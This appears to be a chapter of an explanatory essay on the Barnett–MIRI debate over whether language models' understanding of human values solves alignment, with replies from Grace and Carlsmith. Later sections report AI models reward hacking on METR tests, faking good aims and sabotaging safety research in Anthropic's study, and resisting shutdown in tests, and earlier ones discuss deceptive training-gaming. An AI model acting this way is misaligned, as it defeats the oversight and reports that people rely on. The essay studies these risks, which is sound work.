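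Barnett agreed that MIRI had always distinguished a machine that understands human values from one that cares about them. But he thought there was a task between the two, which MIRI had called value identification: producing a function that takes any outcome and returns how good people would judge it to be. A machine that merely understands people doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie about what it knows or keep quiet.

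Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing this function, because anyone can describe an outcome to the model and ask whether it is good. He expected later models to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He argued that MIRI had predicted two difficulties, specifying the function and getting a machine to pursue it, and that the first had turned out to be easier than MIRI had said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

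The contentment drug shows how much had changed since 2001. A recognizer trained only on faces and voices will rate the drug favorably, because everyone who takes it smiles. A language model can generate objections to it, such as that nobody agreed to have it in the water, or that the violinist is losing her music and her friends. Nobody had to write those objections into the model, because people had been making them in novels and newspapers for centuries.

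When Barnett posted an earlier, shorter version of the argument, one reader objected that knowledge inside a network is useless if nobody can find it. The reader imagined human values as 4,000 unlabeled nodes among a trillion, and asked what would connect them to the machine's motives. Barnett answered that people can ask the network a question in English instead of searching it. That extracts the knowledge, but Barnett accepted that the machine may still not use it when choosing its actions.

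### The ball bearings and the telephone

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the post that putting something into a machine's preferences is different from putting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always meant the preferences. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of one, but improving them should not make anyone much more hopeful about building it. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of that detail has to end up in the machine's goal, and nobody knows how to reliably put even something simple there.

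Another participant summarized the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Barnett, and Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. According to the summary, Yudkowsky thinks good values are a small target that nobody will hit by luck, and Barnett thinks the target can now be described very briefly, with a line of code that calls GPT with a question about what is good.

A critic pointed out that a program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That also takes very little code, and nobody thinks it makes superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger knows nothing about the decision and thinks more slowly than the machine, whereas a language model built into the machine could have the same knowledge and follow its reasoning. This is a real advantage, but the machine still has to consult the model before it acts and abide by the answer,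 and a short description of good values doesn't make it do either.

### Checking the record

Much of the argument was about who had said what, and the dated texts partly support both sides. One example is Soares's paper on value learning, which Barnett dates to 2016. In the abstract, Soares warns that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Yet Barnett quotes another passage, where Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

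MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in its 2017 form, is equally mixed. It states that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals must also be deliberately built to pursue them, and compares such a system to people who know what sex evolved for but use contraceptives anyway. It adds that writing out the operators' full intentions is implausible even for simple tasks, so machines will have to learn them from data. GPT-4's success is therefore a success for the approach MIRI had recommended, though it came more easily than MIRI had expected.

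Barnett also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and first named the difficulty that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett thought near-future systems would not make this kind of mistake. Bensinger answered that even for a small task, it is hard to rank all possible states of the world so that the top-ranked one has a full cauldron and no serious damage. He said this had always been the point, not the broom's grasp of language. Another reader noted that developers already train systems to do limited tasks without first solving the ranking problem.

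The strongest text for Barnett's case is an article on Arbital, a website that explains technical subjects. He assumed Yudkowsky had written it. The article describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. For a superintelligence, which could work out the facts itself, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the only difficulty was ever getting an AI to care about what people value. But Barnett was offering the judgment of an ordinary person, not the full account of people's true values that the article's function must provide.

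The debate also concerned when machines would come to understand people. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected machines to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before they could match people at science. A participant called gallabytes argued that this unexpected order was the important point. Everyone had agreed that a superintelligence would understand people, so gallabytes considered quotations about superintelligence irrelevant and thought the surprise was that a much weaker machine understood people first.

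MIRI is right about the part of its history it most wanted to defend. None of the texts Barnett found predicts a superintelligence that fails to understand people, and several predict the opposite. But Barnett is right that MIRI treated specifying human values as a hard problem in itself, since Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communication. If machines can understand people while they are still weak enough to correct, Bensinger's 2013 premise that the makers must settle the goal before the machine understands them does not hold for language models.

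The two sides drew different lessons from this. Yudkowsky thought the arrival of AI through deep learning was a strong reason for pessimism, because nobody can read such networks. He saw the central role of language as a small reason for hope, because people may be able to follow a machine's thinking if sentences play an essential part in it. He also thought the concepts designers most need to instil, such as "low impact" and "corrigibility" (a machine's willingness to let people correct it), play no part in ordinary human life. A reader answered that people do write about such things. "Keep doing what these people tell you" is a familiar enough idea, though an employee's understanding of it may be a poor guide for a machine that could overpower its employers.

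### When a machine searches for what its judge likes

Designers who took Barnett's suggestion literally could build a powerful planner whose goal is to maximize a language model's verdicts. Soares objected that ordinary judgment, in a person or in GPT-4, is not in the right format for a superintelligence to optimize. A calculation with invented numbers shows what can go wrong.

If a judge mistakes only one terrible plan in 10,000 for a wonderful one, a test on ten terrible plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing such a mistake, so ordinary testing will probably find nothing. At the same error rate, a planner that considers a million terrible plans will come across about 100 that the judge rates as wonderful. If the judge ranks any of those above every good plan, the planner, which picks the highest-rated plan, will choose a terrible one.

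Barnett thought his critics were asking for too much. Yudkowsky's essay on wishes had been about conveying the judgments a person would make, which are already in that person's head. Yudkowsky had also written that he called the problem lethally difficult because nobody was on course to build a powerful machine that would reliably refrain from killing everyone, not because machines had to match human values exactly. Barnett also pointed out that common-sense morality includes caution, so a machine that followed it would avoid drastic, irreversible actions and work out with people what sort of future they wanted.

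This is a good answer if the designers have the machine use common sense to choose its actions, because it will then hesitate over a strange plan as a sensible person would. It does not help if they have a planner maximize a score for common sense, since the planner will find plans that only look cautious.

Good judgment in familiar cases also doesn't guarantee good judgment in new ones. Barnett asked his critics to name a moral reasoning task that people could do and that models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on writing from before 1990, asking it what a superintelligent machine should do, and seeing whether it comes up with something like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. This would show whether the model could recognize that good values are hard to name directly without having read that idea elsewhere.

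Most people would fail Soares's test too, so it is a strange measure of ordinary human judgment, but it addresses the right worry. The text a model learns from contains many opinions about grief, laziness and drug addiction, but none from people who have lived for thirty years on a drug that cannot wear off. Another participant doubted that a model could supply what wiser people would think. A model asked to answer as a more intelligent person would has to guess which of several meanings of "more intelligent" the questioner intends, in a situation that has mostly never existed.

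### Faces with noses

A year before Barnett's post, Katja Grace (2022) questioned in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* whether learned values need to be perfect. She observed that people have somewhat different values and might still differ after a great deal of thought, so human values cover a range. If a machine's values fall within that range, a future it shapes should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person.

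She called the distance between the values a machine learns and the ones its trainers intended *d*, and asked how large *d* is likely to be. More examples should reduce it. People also learn many of their values from examples, so the machine's errors might be about as large as the ordinary differences between people. She made one large exception for a machine that understands it is in training and only pretends to share its trainers' values, because its *d* could be almost anything.

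Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because leaving out a single component can ruin the result. A future without any regard for boredom, for example, might consist of one excellent moment repeated forever. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A philosopher who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose. A learner that has absorbed a huge number of examples will make smaller errors of a different kind.

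This is a strong argument against a learned concept having an enormous gap, but it is a weaker guide to what happens when a machine optimizes. A face generator produces faces typical of its training photographs. Searching for the image that a face recognizer scores highest is a different task, and it can turn up patterns that no person would take for a face. Hibbard's machine had the second task, because it was meant to maximize its recognizer's output.

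Grace also asked for a concrete example of values so close to human ones that training might produce them, yet disastrous in practice. Hibbard's later design may be one. People really want long-term life satisfaction, but Hibbard admitted that a machine that maximized it would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Grace could answer that a machine with a well-learned concept would know people object to such alterations and would take that into account. That seems plausible if the machine's goal is the whole concept, but not if its goal is the satisfaction score.

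She also objected that few machines may maximize anything so relentlessly. Perfect maximization is computationally impossible, and employers tend to prefer staff who do their jobs predictably over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximizers are dangerous to their owners, buyers have a reason to want something milder. She suggested that a system could run a shop profitably by behaving like someone trying to run a shop, without considering how to control its customers' brains.

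### Learning the concept first

A language model learns what people mean by "happy", "honest" and "cheating" while it is learning to predict text, and its developers then train that same network's behavior. This differs from Hibbard's planner, which has a ready-made recognizer, and from Bensinger's seed AI, which has a goal written in advance.

The reward model, the part of language model training that most resembles Hibbard's recognizer, now starts from this knowledge too. It is a program trained to score answers as people would, and developers commonly use its scores to train the language model. A participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that OpenAI's work on summarizing text had built the reward model out of the pretrained language model, so it should begin with everything that model knows. A recognizer made this way doesn't need to learn from labeled photographs what a person is.

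A little training might therefore be enough to make a model act on a concept it already has. If people reward a model for a few thousand honest answers, the simplest adjustment may be to make it act on its existing concept of honesty, and it would then be honest in situations the training never covered. But the model has also learned the concept "what people who rate answers will approve of", and the honest answers fit that concept just as well.

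One participant explained why a better world model doesn't by itself favor the right goal. Suppose, as before, that probability is proportional to 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is now the number of bits it takes to specify a goal given everything the network knows. The odds between the intended goal and a rival that fits the training equally well are then:

P(intended) / P(rival) = 2<sup>*L*(rival) − *L*(intended)</sup>

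Suppose a crude network needs 1,020 bits to specify the intended goal and 1,010 to specify the rival. The rival is then 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, times more likely. A much more capable network needs only 30 bits and 20, but the gap is still 10 bits, so the odds are the same. Better knowledge makes the intended goal more likely only when it narrows that gap, as it did for the learner that no longer had to describe a person in pixels.

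The number of rival goals also matters. A machine with almost any long-term goal may behave well in training so that people will leave it alone, which means many goals would fit the training perfectly. If a thousand of them are as simple as the intended goal, and only simplicity counts, the intended goal has a probability of 1 in 1,001. This assumes that the machine already plans for the distant future and knows it is in training. Nobody has measured how real training weighs such goals. The participant thought it unclear, for instance, whether a deceptive goal would be simpler than the plain goal of predicting text.

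### Why facts correct beliefs more readily than goals

Bensinger gave another reason to expect understanding without caring: reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A machine that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about chemistry and economics too, and its predictions will fail, but it can be superb at all three while being indifferent to human welfare. Training for competence therefore improves a machine's beliefs in all these fields, but someone has to target its goals separately.

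A reader replied that a training program can penalize errors in anything its designers choose to measure. If half of the examples test whether the model does the right thing, training penalizes wrong conduct as much as false beliefs about physics. The corrections also become finer as the model improves. A model that learns never to lie will eventually lose points for truthfully telling a murderer where his victim is hiding, and will learn the exception.

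Bensinger answered with a thought experiment in which designers want a machine to fill the universe with diamond. Training happens to give the machine the goal of calculating digits of pi, and the belief that making diamonds for now will let it calculate more digits. It makes diamonds as diligently as a machine that really wants them, so it earns the same score and training doesn't correct its goal.

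Both are right about part of the problem. Training can correct a bad goal only where that goal leads to bad conduct and somebody notices. Similarly, levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end could not teach an agent to pursue the coin rather than move right. People can add cases in which the intended goal and the bad one lead to different conduct, but a machine that anticipates tests may recognize those cases.

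### The 2025 book and Carlsmith's answer

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adapting it to the new technology. The older stories often began with programmers who write a goal that leaves something out. In the book, they argue that training, rather than a goal anyone wrote, gives a machine a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores. Once the machine is powerful enough, those drives lead it to do things that are catastrophic for people. They draw a comparison with natural selection, as MIRI's agenda had done.

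The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered the book in an essay written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He pointed out that natural selection could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. A language model, however, has concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in its development. He granted that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but he thought that having the concept so early made training more likely to build the model's motives out of it.

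He also accused pessimists of counting every case of strange chatbot behavior as evidence that the problem is hard, but not counting the many cases of good behavior in new situations as evidence that it is easy. He thought models had generalized fairly well beyond their training, better than one would expect from an utterly alien mind. When models deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they mostly did so for reasons a person could recognize, such as finishing a task or protecting a value their developers had given them.

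Carlsmith's main argument was that a machine needs nearly perfect values only if people intend to let it run the world. This argument did not depend on machines being like people. He found it quite plausible that their motives were strange, and some of the machines' private reasoning that researchers had published struck him as creepy. He wanted machines that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thought a machine with odd motives could do both. Image recognizers, for example, can make mistakes no person would make when a picture is changed slightly, yet they are reliable enough for much practical work.

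The distinction helps with the case of the contentment drug. A machine whose goal is human happiness needs to know whether the violinist is happy, but one that is merely unwilling to drug people without permission can leave that question to her. This refusal is about the machine's own actions, so a slight error in its concept of happiness need not be disastrous.

But Carlsmith acknowledged that a machine with some long-term ambition might look for the nearest plan its scruples don't forbid, as Loosemore's machine did when it sold the drug honestly instead of forcing it on anyone. He also admitted that odd motives make it harder to predict how a machine will behave in new situations, and that a machine might fake good motives. He thought it extremely dangerous to rely on alien minds more intelligent than people to turn down power, and he wanted that reliance to be as brief as possible.

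### Models that break rules they understand

Barnett later restated his case in terms of what language models do, complaining that people kept answering a claim about understanding that he had not made. He argued that the models actually carry out what users mean, let people switch them off, and don't pursue long-term projects that nobody gave them. He thought the literal-minded optimizer of the old stories described these systems poorly.

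One critic replied that MIRI had expected machines to behave well when they were too weak to seize power. The critic quoted a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which each improvement makes AI systems safer, people conclude that intelligence brings safety, and the final machine turns on them. Barnett answered that the objection would be valid only if current models were pretending to be good as part of a plan to take over, and he did not believe they were.

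That answer rules out deliberate deceit, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's point from 2003 that a machine may treat people well without any pretense and then stop once it has an easier way to get smiles. To learn whether a model cares about what its users mean, researchers have to look at cases where it can earn a high score by doing something else.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, described models that earned high scores in ways the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. METR had given models automatically scored programming and research tasks, and some models exploited faults in the scoring program or interfered with the test. When METR asked about this behavior, the models could say that users would not want it, and they disavowed cheating as a strategy.

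These models therefore knew what people meant and did something else. Bensinger argued that this was possible, while Hibbard and Loosemore thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would not do it. The cheating was far less serious than a takeover, and a model's answer to a question afterwards may not reflect anything it considered while it was working. But ignorance of the users' wishes doesn't explain the cheating well, so teaching the models more about what people want would probably not stop it.

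Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, bears on how conduct and concepts become connected. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded. It sometimes pretended to have good aims, cooperated with people who had harmful ones, and tried to sabotage research intended to catch such behavior.

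A narrow habit of exploiting test programs would not have spread like this. The most likely explanation is that training strengthened a broader pattern the model had learned from human writing, in which people who knowingly cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Carlsmith's expectation that human concepts would shape a model's motives is therefore correct in this case, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because the concepts a model learns from people include dishonest characters as well as honest ones.

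Ordinary safety training only partly repaired the damage. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training but still misbehaved when it worked alone on longer tasks. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did using more varied situations in the safety training. The most surprising remedy that also worked better was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but it showed little of the other bad behavior.

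That instruction didn't change the rewards or the actions they reinforced, but it changed what those actions meant, much as lying in a game of poker doesn't make someone a liar. Hibbard had hoped that a machine's understanding would enrich the simple values it started with. In this experiment, the model's understanding did affect what it learned from a simple reward, but whether that made the model better or worse depended on how its trainers had described the task.

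Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's view of the problem, conceded in the 2023 discussion that models already cared about people's preferences to some extent. He thought the difficulty was making powerful models care robustly. They would need to have no competing aims, such as predicting text accurately, and to generalize to what people want instead of what people approve of, even under far more pressure to find a high-scoring plan. He said he would become more hopeful if developers could build a model that users could not talk out of its rules, even without extra filters to catch its mistakes.
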